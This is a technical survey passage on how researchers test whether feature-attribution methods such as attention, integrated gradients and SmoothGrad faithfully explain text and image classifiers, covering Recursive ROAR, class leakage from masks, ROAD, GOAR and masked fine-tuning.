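Each area is the sum of a column, with the first and last rows counted at half their value, multiplied by the step of 0.25. The areas are 10.5 for method A, −2.25 for method B and 24 for the ideal ranking. Dividing by the ideal ranking's area gives a RACU of 10.5 / 24, or 44%, for method A and −9% for method B.

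The division makes datasets comparable when they differ in how much accuracy there is to lose, but it hides where on the curve the difference arose. A method that beats chance over the first 20% of the words and does worse than chance afterwards can score near 0, even though it would work well for someone who looks only at the top few words of a heatmap.

The ideal ranking is not a true maximum either. Madsen and colleagues point out that signed scores, which separate words that support the label from words that count against it, can push a model's performance below its level on fully masked text. If a positive review reads "great acting, dull plot", masking "great" first leaves "dull", and the model may now call the review negative, which is worse than guessing. In their 2024 tests, which use the same measure without repeated retraining, integrated gradients scored 105.6% on film-review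 sentences with signed scores and 45.3% with absolute values. Input times gradient rose from −12.2% with signs to 23.5% without. The same method can therefore score above or below chance depending on whether it keeps the signs, and Madsen and colleagues complain that many papers don't state which version they use.

### Eight datasets and two architectures

Madsen's group ran Recursive ROAR on eight datasets in 2022. Five were also used in the earlier experiments: SST, IMDB, Diabetes, Anemia and SNLI. The other three came from bAbI, a collection of computer-generated stories with questions that require one, two or three facts from the story.

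They trained a BiLSTM with an attention layer, the kind of model in the 2019 dispute, and RoBERTa-base, a pretrained transformer. For the BiLSTM they tested attention weights, gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients. For RoBERTa they tested only the three gradient-based measures. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

No method came first everywhere. On the BiLSTM, attention and integrated gradients changed places between two of the datasets:

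| RACU, BiLSTM (%) | SST | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | 36.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | −13.9 |

Integrated gradients leads by 22 points on single sentences from reviews (SST) but trails by 50 on sentence pairs (SNLI), where it does worse than picking words at random. A researcher who tested on only one of these datasets would advise against attention if it was SST and against integrated gradients if it was SNLI.

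For RoBERTa the scores below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, show another reversal.

| RACU, RoBERTa-base (%) | SST | bAbI, two facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1 (23.9 to 27.7) | 57.8 (55.8 to 59.8) |
| Input times gradient | 18.6 (14.0 to 22.7) | 48.1 (44.6 to 51.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 (31.4 to 34.7) | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) |

Integrated gradients scores higher than the plain gradient on SST and lower on bAbI. Their intervals don't overlap on either dataset, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the differences. All six scores are well above zero, whereas in Hooker and colleagues' tests on photographs, both the gradient and integrated gradients did worse than random removal.

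Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. They note that Bastings and co-authors reached the same conclusion in a different way, by planting known shortcuts in real datasets and checking which methods found them.

Cai and colleagues' complaint about negative scores applies less to these numbers, because the RoBERTa scores in the table rank words by absolute value and attention weights are never negative.

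Positive results are more trustworthy than negative ones. Masks that reveal the label raise the retrained model's accuracy, which makes a method look worse than it is. This could explain some of integrated gradients' −13.9 on SNLI, but not attention's 36.5, which if anything would be too low.

### What the attention scores support

Madsen's group took the BiLSTM results as evidence that attention can be faithful, contrary to the general trend of earlier findings. The SNLI results support this well, since masking the most-attended words hurt performance clearly more than masking random ones, even after a new model was trained on the masked text and could learn to use the remaining words.

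The test also works on the words themselves. Serrano and Smith zeroed attention weights, which leaves the same evidence available in the hidden states of neighbouring words. Masking "dull" in the text removes it from every hidden state that would have copied it, which is closer to what readers take a heatmap to show.

However, the claim is narrower than "attention is faithful". On Anemia, attention scored barely above zero, which is little support for showing doctors attention heatmaps of discharge notes. Equal weights had lowered the F1 score of Wiegreffe and Pinter's model on Anemia, so the attention layer does help there. Apparently an attention layer can help a model even when the words it weights most heavily aren't necessary for the task.

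The claim also doesn't extend to transformers. The 2022 results include no attention score for RoBERTa, so they don't show whether averaged attention, rollout or a single head would have passed.

With steps of 10% and five seeds, the SNLI result rests on dozens of trained BiLSTMs, nearly all of which learned from incomplete text. It shows that attention in this architecture, trained in the ordinary way on this dataset, tends to pick out words that matter, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to believe a particular heatmap from a single trained BiLSTM. Even if ordinary BiLSTMs scored well on average, that wouldn't reveal a model like Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, which predicts accurately but has misleading attention weights.

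### Beside the results of 2019

The positive scores don't refute Jain and Wallace's findings, because the two sets of experiments test different things. Jain and Wallace checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as gradients and leave-one-out. Recursive ROAR checks whether the top-ranked words are more important than random words. A ranking can pass the second check despite many mistakes, as method B did in the first section's example.

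The SNLI result also weakens the first check as a test of attention. Integrated gradients was worse than chance on SNLI, so agreement with it there would not be evidence that attention is faithful. The two kinds of test are more consistent than their main findings suggest. SNLI was already the exception in the earlier comparisons of rankings, and on SST, where Neely and colleagues found attention to be the outlier, Recursive ROAR puts integrated gradients well ahead of attention.

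Equal attention weights hardly hurt Wiegreffe and Pinter's BiLSTM on SST, yet attention still scores 15.7 on that dataset in the recursive test. Both results can hold if the trained weights point to informative words while the hidden states at other positions carry the same information. The weights would then show fairly well which words matter but poorly describe how the attention layer reaches its answer. Whether to call them faithful depends on which of these they are supposed to explain.

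A fixed list of sentiment words would also beat random masking on film reviews, because words like "great" and "dull" help predict the label however a given classifier uses them. A harder control would rank words by how strongly they are associated with a label across the dataset. An attribution method that beat this control would show that its scores contain some information about the model as well as about film reviews.

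### Later use of the method

The main later use of Recursive ROAR comes from Madsen himself, who had become one of its critics by 2024. Madsen and colleagues object that the method takes a lot of computation, that its masks leak the correct label into training, and that it measures a proxy instead of the model of interest. They kept the recursive masking and the RACU score but replaced the repeated retraining with a single RoBERTa model trained to handle masked text.

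The scores rose for all three methods that the two studies share:

| RACU, RoBERTa-base (%) | SST, recursive retraining | SST, one model | bAbI two facts, recursive retraining | bAbI two facts, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 96.3 |
| Input times gradient | 18.6 | 23.5 | 48.1 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 98.3 |

On SST, the methods rank in the same order in both tests, which gives some support to the older ranking. On bAbI, however, integrated gradients moves from last place to first, although its interval (94.4 to 103.8) overlaps almost entirely with the gradient's (93.5 to 103.1). So the reversal that Recursive ROAR found for RoBERTa may have come partly from the retraining.

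Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect. Both columns describe RoBERTa-base, but the training differs, so the explanations may be more faithful for the newer model. The newer test may also be better at detecting faithfulness that the older one missed, since leaked labels don't inflate its accuracy. The table can't distinguish between these possibilities. Madsen and colleagues also didn't measure an ordinary RoBERTa without retraining because, they argue, masked text would be out-of-distribution for it and the result would be meaningless.

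The comparison includes no attention score, so it does not change the BiLSTM findings. The reversal on SNLI and SST could in principle shift in the same way as the one on bAbI, and repeating the test on a BiLSTM trained to accept masks would check this directly.

Recursive ROAR also assumes that retraining makes masked text familiar to the model. Madsen and colleagues note that neither Hooker's group nor their own 2022 paper tested this. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) accept that retraining deals with unfamiliar inputs but object that masks based on the explanation leak information, so they fine-tune on random masks instead.

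## What a mask itself reveals or destroys

In ROAR and Recursive ROAR, the attribution scores determine which words or pixels to remove, and the new model trains on the resulting gaps as well as on what remains. The positions of the gaps can reveal the correct label, which raises the new model's accuracy and makes the attribution method look worse than it is. Scores that produce one large gap can look better than they are, because removing a block of pixels destroys far more of the information in a photograph than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

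### Masking a word in only one class

Suppose a classifier treats "bad" as strong evidence that a review is negative. The tester scores each word in a training review by how much it supports the review's correct label, so "bad" gets a high score in negative reviews and a low one in a positive review such as "not bad at all". Masking the top-scored words then removes "bad" from the negative reviews only, and a new model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) call this class leakage in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, which introduced Recursive ROAR.

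Leakage can make accuracy higher than it was before masking. Madsen and colleagues give the example of "and", which might be more common in positive sentences. Say it appears in 60 of 100 positive sentences and 40 of 100 negative ones. A model that used only this word would be right 60% of the time. If masking removes "and" from all the positive sentences and none of the negative ones, a new model can label the 40 sentences that still contain it negative and everything else positive. It would then be right on 140 of the 200 sentences, or 70%. Removing the word from both classes would have reduced accuracy to 50%.

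The clearest sign of leakage in their results is that RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3, where each question requires three facts, rises slightly when the share of masked words reaches 60%, even though the model has less text to work with. Integrated gradients has a RACU of −27.9% on this task, compared with 34.0% for the plain gradient. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because RoBERTa was erratic even on the unmasked stories (81% on average, with a 95% interval from 61 to 88%). But performance also rose in a separate experiment that used integrated gradients to mask one token at a time, and it did so after only two tokens were masked.

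Madsen and colleagues saw such rises mainly on bAbI, which they find somewhat encouraging because its stories are artificial. But only severe leakage makes the curve rise. If leakage merely slows the fall in accuracy, the curve looks just like that of a poor attribution method.

The tester could avoid using the correct label by explaining the label the model predicts. Madsen and colleagues reject this because masking the words behind a wrong prediction would help the next model, and the result would depend on how often the first model was wrong. This change would also make little difference for an accurate model, whose predictions nearly always match the correct labels.

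Recursion helps to some extent. Once a retrained model uses "bad" as evidence for "positive", a faithful method will give the word a high score in the positive reviews, and the next round will mask it there too. Ranking inputs by the absolute value of their scores can also help, because it removes evidence against the correct label as well as evidence for it. In an example from Cai and colleagues, removing 90% of the pixels this way, using integrated gradients, left accuracy 6% below random removal. Ranking by signed scores gave a higher accuracy, because parts of the object had negative scores and stayed in the image. Ignoring the sign doesn't help if an input's score in the other class is close to 0, as it could be for "and".

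Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. This holds when the tester removes the top-scored words and compares the result with random masking, since extra clues can only help a well-trained model. But when two methods are compared with each other, one that leaks less can score higher than a more faithful one that leaks more. Integrated gradients uses the correct label to choose which words to mask and raw attention doesn't, so some of attention's 50-point lead on SNLI may reflect the difference in leakage.

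The argument also fails for the reverse test, which keeps the top-scored inputs and removes the rest. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a meaningless score map that leads the tester to remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can tell the classes apart by where the pixels are missing, so the map gets the best possible result on the test.

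### The outline of the gap

In images, masking the pixels marked by even a good score map can leak the label. Rong and colleagues' main example is a network that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A faithful map marks the object, so if the tester paints the marked pixels grey, the grey patch shows where the object was, and a retrained network can be right every time by using the patch alone. Similarly, masking a bird with a precise map may leave a bird-shaped hole that reveals the label.

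To measure how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. With masks from integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for a network trained on the full photographs. They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been replaced. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour, so a retrained classifier should also be able to find the mask's outline.

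They describe the problem with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(C; x') = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is everything the filled image reveals about the label, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask alone reveals. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image.

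For the left-or-right task, where the label is worth one bit, the terms are as follows.

| Fill | Image, given the mask | Mask alone | Mask, given the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convincing empty background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows use the same mask. With a grey fill, the image shows where the mask is, so nothing cancels the second term and the network can reach 100% accuracy. A convincing background hides where the mask was, so the last two terms cancel and the network can only guess.

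*Hide&Seek* (2026) proposes a stricter solution, drawing the missing values from their probability distribution given the remaining inputs. Filled images would then follow the same distribution as real ones, so a network could not detect the mask. The derivation assumes that the choice of which inputs to mask is fixed, but a choice based on a heatmap depends on the input values. Even a perfect fill would also undo the removal in the left-or-right task. If every image contains an object and the right half is empty, the object must be on the left, so the fill would put one back there.

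### ROAD: hiding the gap and skipping the retraining

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), uses a simpler fill. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, where the four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have brightness 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and the diagonal ones are all 0.6, the fill is 1.8/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on one another, so ROAD solves for them together. It also adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the exact averages.

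The new, interpolated fill lowered the accuracy of retrained networks. With half the pixels removed according to noise-averaged integrated gradients, a retrained network reached 74.95% with a constant fill and 67.52% with the interpolated one. Both fills keep the same original pixels, so the gap of about 7 points is probably due mostly to the visible mask.

Rong and colleagues then checked whether different versions of the test agree. They ranked eight attribution methods, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first, with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations between these rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Food-101 contains larger photographs of dishes.

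| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, interpolated | Food-101, constant | Food-101, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Two removal orders, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

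They conclude from the last two rows that testers can skip retraining. ROAD therefore tests the original network, which answers the objection that ROAR evaluates a different one. It also takes only 33 seconds per method on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

Only the rankings agree. With half the pixels removed in the example above, the original network's accuracy was 45.63%, about 22 points below the retrained network's. The interpolated images are therefore still unlike those the original network was trained on. With a tenth removed, the gap was 2 points, compared with 31 for the constant fill, so ROAD is easier to trust when it removes few pixels.

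The evidence that ROAD makes the two removal orders agree is weaker. On Food-101 without retraining, the version Rong and colleagues recommend, the correlation fell from 0.32 to −0.03. They call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves were often very close. They also tried filling the gaps with a generative network, which hid the mask better than interpolation did. If leakage caused most of the disagreement, this fill should have brought the two orders closest together, but on CIFAR-10 the correlations were only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generated pixels sometimes added new features, such as patterns on a dog's coat, which may have cancelled the benefit.

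A wider comparison of tests, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), found ROAD no better than simple baselines once the models and datasets were more varied. Cai and colleagues object that attribution scores often depend on a reference value, so a test that fills masked inputs with unrelated values may be biased against them. But a fill that matches the reference favours the methods that use it, so the objection is a reason to report results for several fills rather than to avoid ROAD.

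### One block against scattered pixels

The second problem doesn't involve the label. In the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo ran ROAR with two random controls on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One removes individual pixels at random, and the other removes a randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

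| Share removed | Random pixels | One random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.756 | 0.659 |
| 30% | 0.727 | 0.438 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.282 |
| 70% | 0.677 | 0.171 |
| 90% | 0.620 | 0.053 |

Neither control uses any information about the network, yet the block looks like an excellent attribution method compared with the scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar (Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10), so a network can infer much of what scattered masking hides from the pixels that remain nearby. This is harder with a block, which can cover the whole head of a bird.

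This affects how to read the earlier ROAR results, where the main control was randomly chosen pixels. A method with a retrained accuracy of 0.40 after removing half of each CUB-200 photograph would do far better than random pixels but much worse than a random block. The problem matters for vision transformers, whose attention scores apply to whole patches. Removing a patch removes a small block, so random patches would be a fairer control for attention than random pixels, which are too easy to beat.

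### Blurring the scores

Song and colleagues then tested whether ROAR rewards blurry score maps. They smoothed each map with a Gaussian filter, which averages every score with those around it, or with a filter that replaces every score with the highest one nearby. Neither filter uses the photograph or the network. The researchers compared smoothed and original maps on three datasets, for nine kinds of map and with 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels removed, for a total of 81 comparisons per filter.

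| Test | Gaussian filter improved the result | Highest-nearby filter improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These figures count improvements of any size, and some were small. The comparisons are also not independent, since many share the same networks and photographs. Still, the direction is very consistent. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already so coarse that a little smoothing hardly changes them.

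Smoothing also makes the outline of a mask less precise, so part of the gain under ROAR could come from reduced leakage. Reduced leakage can't explain the result for the random block, whose position is unrelated to the label. The gain was also at least as common under ROAD, which hides the outline much better than ROAR does. ROAD may even favor large gaps more than ROAR does, because interpolation restores a single missing pixel quite well but can't restore the middle of a block.

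Song and colleagues also measured how scattered the masks were, using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring positions. On a 4 by 4 grid with half the squares removed, a chessboard pattern has 24 pairs of neighbours that differ, and removing the left half gives 4. Across the unsmoothed maps, total variation accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. This correlation doesn't prove that mask shape causes the differences in accuracy, because the methods with smoother maps might also be more faithful. The smoothing experiment is better evidence because it changes only the map.

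Even so, researchers still use ROAD as a check against leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports ROAD results for three ImageNet classifiers. On two of them, its method and a rival called BIG differ by only about 0.001 to 0.003 when the most important pixels are removed first. With gaps this small, a slight difference in the smoothness of the maps could decide which method ranks higher.

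### What the theorem proves

Song and colleagues base their argument on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It implies that altering a score map can't add information about the network unless the alteration uses the network or the photograph again. They prove that an alteration that uses neither can improve the ROAR result while destroying all the information the map contained about the network.

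The proof uses an image with two pixels. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the first pixel. The score map is equally likely to be (2, 1), meaning the network supposedly relies on the first pixel, or (1, 2), meaning it supposedly relies on the second. The tester removes the higher-scoring pixel by setting it to 0.

If the map is (2, 1), the tester removes the first pixel, and a retrained network's accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. If the map is (1, 2), the first pixel stays and the network can reach 100%. The average is 75%. Replacing the first score in each map with the sum of both scores, 3, and the second with slightly less, say 2.5, turns both maps into (3, 2.5), which no longer indicates what the network relied on. The tester now always removes the first pixel, and accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR result.

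This proof refutes the claim that a map with a better ROAR score must contain more information about the network. But the alteration in the proof improves the score only because it happens to favour the pixel that determines the label. An equally uninformed alteration that always favoured the second pixel would have given the worst possible result. The proof shows that the problem can occur, but the evidence that ordinary smoothing often causes it comes only from the experiments.

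The theorem also doesn't show that smoothing makes a heatmap less faithful. A removal test uses only the ranking of the pixels, and averaging a noisy map can improve its ranking without adding information, just as slightly blurring a grainy photograph can make a face easier to recognise. Some of the 76 improvements may therefore be real. And the theorem doesn't cover squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, the two successful methods in Hooker and colleagues' tests, because both run the network again on every noisy copy. Their lead over random pixels could be due to better scores, larger gaps or both.

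Song and colleagues recommend keeping ROAR and reporting total variation next to the scores. They warn that their results come from images, where neighbouring inputs are closely related, so text may behave differently.

### GOAR: shifting the image instead of removing pixels

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem starts with removing whole pixels. (Junghoon Seo also co-wrote *On Pitfalls*.) Suppose the images in one class have two pixels with values (1, 1) and those in the other class have (−1, −1). Setting the first pixel to 0 gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a new network can still tell apart. If we instead describe the same images by the sum and difference of their pixels, they become (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and setting the sum to 0 makes the classes identical. ROAR's result therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe the image.

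They also object that removal is all or nothing. If two pixels each suffice to separate the classes, accuracy falls only when both are removed. A map that scores them 1 and 2 gets the same result as one that scores them 2 and 1, even if only the first map has the right proportions.

GOAR treats the scores as a direction in which to move the image:

1. Compute the scores for every image and subtract them from the pixel values, multiplied by a chosen strength.
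2. Add a little noise and use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into natural ones, to clean up the result.
3. Train a new classifier on the shifted images.
4. Repeat with greater strengths, and count the images that a new classifier has misclassified at any strength so far.

In the two-pixel example, subtracting (1, 1) from the first class and (−1, −1) from the second moves both to (0, 0), where no classifier can separate them. Subtracting twice as much swaps the classes' positions and makes them separable again, so step 4 keeps a running count.

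Park and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 64 inputs, mixing the known direction that separates the classes with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR's results got worse as the noise increased, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same results for good and bad directions. On real image datasets, every attribution method scored worse than random under ROAR and ROAD, but GOAR clearly separated the methods and consistently ranked the plain gradient and SmoothGrad highest.

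The test itself may partly produce that ranking. The gradient is the direction in which a small shift changes the class score fastest, so a test that shifts images should favour it, just as a deletion test favours a method that uses the same replacement value. GOAR also depends heavily on the diffusion model. Without step 2, all the methods again scored worse than random, because the new classifiers learned to recognise traces of the subtracted attribution scores, which is another form of class leakage. Cai and colleagues object that using a generative model prevents precise control over what the test changes.

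Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels, which is how most people read a heatmap. GOAR is even less suited to attention weights. They are never negative, so subtracting them would only darken the patches with the most attention. In text, subtracting a score from a word has no obvious meaning.

### What a random control has to match

In an image test, a fair random control must use the same fill and remove the same share of pixels as the attribution method. Its gaps must also have a similar shape, and its masks must reveal about as much about the label. Randomly chosen pixels usually fail the last two conditions. Removing them does too little damage, which makes the attribution method look better than it is, and their positions reveal nothing about the label, which makes it look worse. These errors may not cancel, so a score slightly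 above or below random is weak evidence of whether the method is faithful.

One way to match all four is to give each photograph the mask of another photograph from the same class. This preserves the gaps' sizes and shapes, and how often each kind of mask occurs in each class. If each photograph's own mask still lowers accuracy more, the method's scores must contain information specific to that photograph. An edge filter might pass this test too, so the tester would also need masks that a different network produced for the same photograph. Jain and colleagues used heatmaps from another architecture in this way to check their removal test.

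For text, the control could mask each word as often in each class as the method does, but in randomly chosen reviews. If the method masks "bad" in 90% of the negative reviews that contain it and 5% of the positive ones, the control would too. This reproduces the leakage from individual words, but it also builds into the control the method's results about which words matter across the dataset. If the method outperformed this control, that would show that its scores fit individual reviews. If it didn't, it might still have correctly identified the words that the model relies on in general.

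## Models trained once to accept masked inputs

Class leakage arises because the retrained model learns from masks that depend on the label. Random masks don't depend on the label, so a tester can train one model on randomly masked inputs and use it to test every attribution method. The model sees the methods' masks only at test time, when it can no longer learn to infer the label from their shape. This replaces dozens of training runs with one, and in most versions the tested model is also the one that the scores explain.

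### What to predict from an incomplete text

Ordinary training doesn't determine what a classifier should output for a text with missing words. A sensible output is an average over the words that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{u} p(y \mid x_S, u)\; p(u \mid x_S)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $x_S$ denotes the remaining words, and $u$ is a possible filling. Suppose the missing word in "a ___ film" is "great" 60% of the time and "dull" 40% of the time, and the probability of "positive" is 0.95 with "great" and 0.05 with "dull". The output for "positive" should then be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

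When several words are missing, there are far too many ways to fill the gaps to average the model's predictions over all of them. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) instead hides random words during training. It cites a proof from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) that a model which predicts as well as possible on such inputs must output these averages.

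Vafa and colleagues demonstrated this with strings of 17 random binary digits, each followed by an equals sign and the majority digit. A model given only a few of the digits should be uncertain about the answer. Ordinary training produced a model whose probabilities did not reflect this uncertainty, while training with hidden digits produced roughly the right probabilities. The two models did equally well on complete strings. GPT-2 had a similar fault. When given only the word "the" at any position except the start of a text, it predicted another "the". Brief extra training fixed this without making GPT-2 worse on complete texts.

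If masking is equally likely to leave any subset of words, a 100-word text keeps between 40 and 60 words about 96% of the time, so the model is almost never trained on a text with only five words left. Vafa and colleagues therefore drew subsets of varying lengths.

### Which model the test measures

Hooker and colleagues avoid unfamiliar inputs because such inputs make it impossible to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of the input being unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree with this reason in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that for one particular trained model there is nothing to separate, since the tester replaced some words and the output changed, and that a model that found the masked text familiar would be a different model.

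Hase and colleagues object that when inputs are unfamiliar to the model, explanations partly reflect accidents of training. They imagine a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends on things like the random starting values. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 0.97 probability of being positive. If its output for the mask token is 0.90, the word's leave-one-out score is 0.07. With a different random start, the mask output might be 0.20 and the score 0.77. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, and Hase and colleagues call explanations that convey something else "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

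Counterfactual Training adds a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Researchers explain and test this same model, so the test measures the model that does the task. Its accuracy on complete texts was 0.7 points lower than with standard training, averaged over six datasets.

Vafa and colleagues also test the model they explain, the version of GPT-2 after the extra training. For each word it predicts, they look for the smallest set of earlier words that would lead to the same prediction. The search starts with no words and keeps adding whichever one most raises the probability of the predicted word. In one example, the set already contains "dogs" and the predicted word is "bark". Adding "loud" gives a probability of 0.41 and adding "hungry" gives 0.13, so the search adds "loud". They report that these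 sets were more faithful than ones based on gradients or attention weights, but the search directly optimises a form of sufficiency, which gives it a large advantage on tests of sufficiency.

Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to assess explanation methods that train two networks together, one to select a few inputs and one to predict the label from the selection. The selecting network can encode the label in its choice of inputs. For example, it might keep a top-left pixel for every handwritten 3 and a top-right pixel for every 8, and the predicting network would learn the code. EVAL-X trains on random selections, so it doesn't learn the code and gives such explanations a poor score.

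Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X is not the model that performs the task, so its scores may not show whether an explanation is faithful to that model. I think the objection holds when the goal is to explain an existing classifier. If a network recognises huskies only by the snow, an evaluator trained on the same photographs could rate a map that highlights the dog as highly as one that highlights the snow. Like ROAR, EVAL-X measures whether the selected inputs contain evidence for the label, but it doesn't need a new model for every method.

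### How masked training changes the scores

Hase and colleagues measured how well ordinary models handle missing words by removing 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random. They compared five removal methods on two datasets, SNLI and SST. Masking inside the attention computation and using the mask token reduced accuracy the least. Setting word vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than the mask token did, and averaging over likely fillings from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The result for averaging is surprising because that method follows from the formula above. However, the formula holds only if the fillings come from the right distribution and the model handles each filled text well, and either condition can fail.

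Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on masked SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between kinds of removal, leaving at most about 2 points between attention masking and zero vectors. So the choice of replacement value matters much less once a model has trained with that value. Some of the gain probably comes from the model learning to guess the label from partial evidence, not only from the masks becoming familiar.

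The faithfulness scores also changed. The table gives results for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points of the predicted class's probability. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
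| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always determines the prediction. Random search tries many random sets and keeps the best. Parallel Local Search, Hase and colleagues' method, starts from ten random sets and improves each one by small changes. All methods had the same limit, typically 1,000 passes through the model per explanation.

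On an ordinary model, random search finds a few words that, on their own, make the model slightly more confident than the whole text does. Hase and colleagues think this happens because unfamiliar inputs easily push the model's confidence to 0 or 1, so a search soon finds one that scores well. Such sets of words are harder to find after the model has been trained on masked inputs.

Masked training also reverses the ranking of Anchors and LIME on sufficiency. Anchors does better on the ordinary model, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap either before or after the change. The five methods keep the same order on comprehensiveness.

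### Masked fine-tuning, step by step

Counterfactual Training uses four fixed levels of masking, but a removal test can mask any share of the text, from none to all. Madsen and colleagues designed masked fine-tuning to cover the whole range. They use RoBERTa, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, but with only a small share of each text masked. Fine-tuning it for a task can remove its ability to handle even that much masking.

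1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch whole.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100%, all rates being equally likely, and mask that share of its tokens at random.
3. Use two copies of the validation texts, one whole and one masked, to decide which stage of the training to keep.
4. Mask the test texts in steps of 10%, as in Recursive ROAR, but use this one model throughout instead of retraining.
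5. After each step, check statistically whether the masked texts are in-distribution.

Without retraining, the tester only has to score the test texts instead of the whole training set.

The check in step 5 is a method called MaSF, which Madsen and colleagues adapted from computer vision. It first records the model's internal values on validation texts, masked in the same way as the training texts. For a new text, it computes how unusual each internal value is compared with that record. If only 2% of the validation texts have a value as extreme, the p-value is 0.02. With thousands of values, some will look unusual by chance, so the method corrects for their number. Within each layer it sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and computes

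$$\min_i \frac{N}{i}\, p_{(i)}$$

For p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, the candidates are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60, so the result is 0.03. The method then combines the p-values across layers and texts into one, and a value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the masked texts are out-of-distribution.

This check is useful because inputs masked according to attribution scores could be out-of-distribution for a model trained only on random masks. Models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, and models with ordinary fine-tuning did not. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a pass can't prove the inputs are in-distribution, but the failures of the ordinary models show that the check can detect a problem. On a few datasets, including the bAbI stories that require two facts, the check flagged fully masked texts even after masked fine-tuning. These flags are doubtful, since they probably arose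 because very few validation texts are fully masked.

A simpler check is to mask the whole text. This leaves only its length, so a sensible model should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Models did so after masked fine-tuning but did worse after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Results on 16 datasets

Averaged over the 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on complete texts, and on some datasets accuracy rose. Training took about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning. The average excludes runs that failed to converge, which were up to three of five runs with the larger RoBERTa on two of the bAbI tasks. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to training settings not tuned for artificial stories. Masking every training text, instead of half of them, lowered accuracy and often made training unstable.

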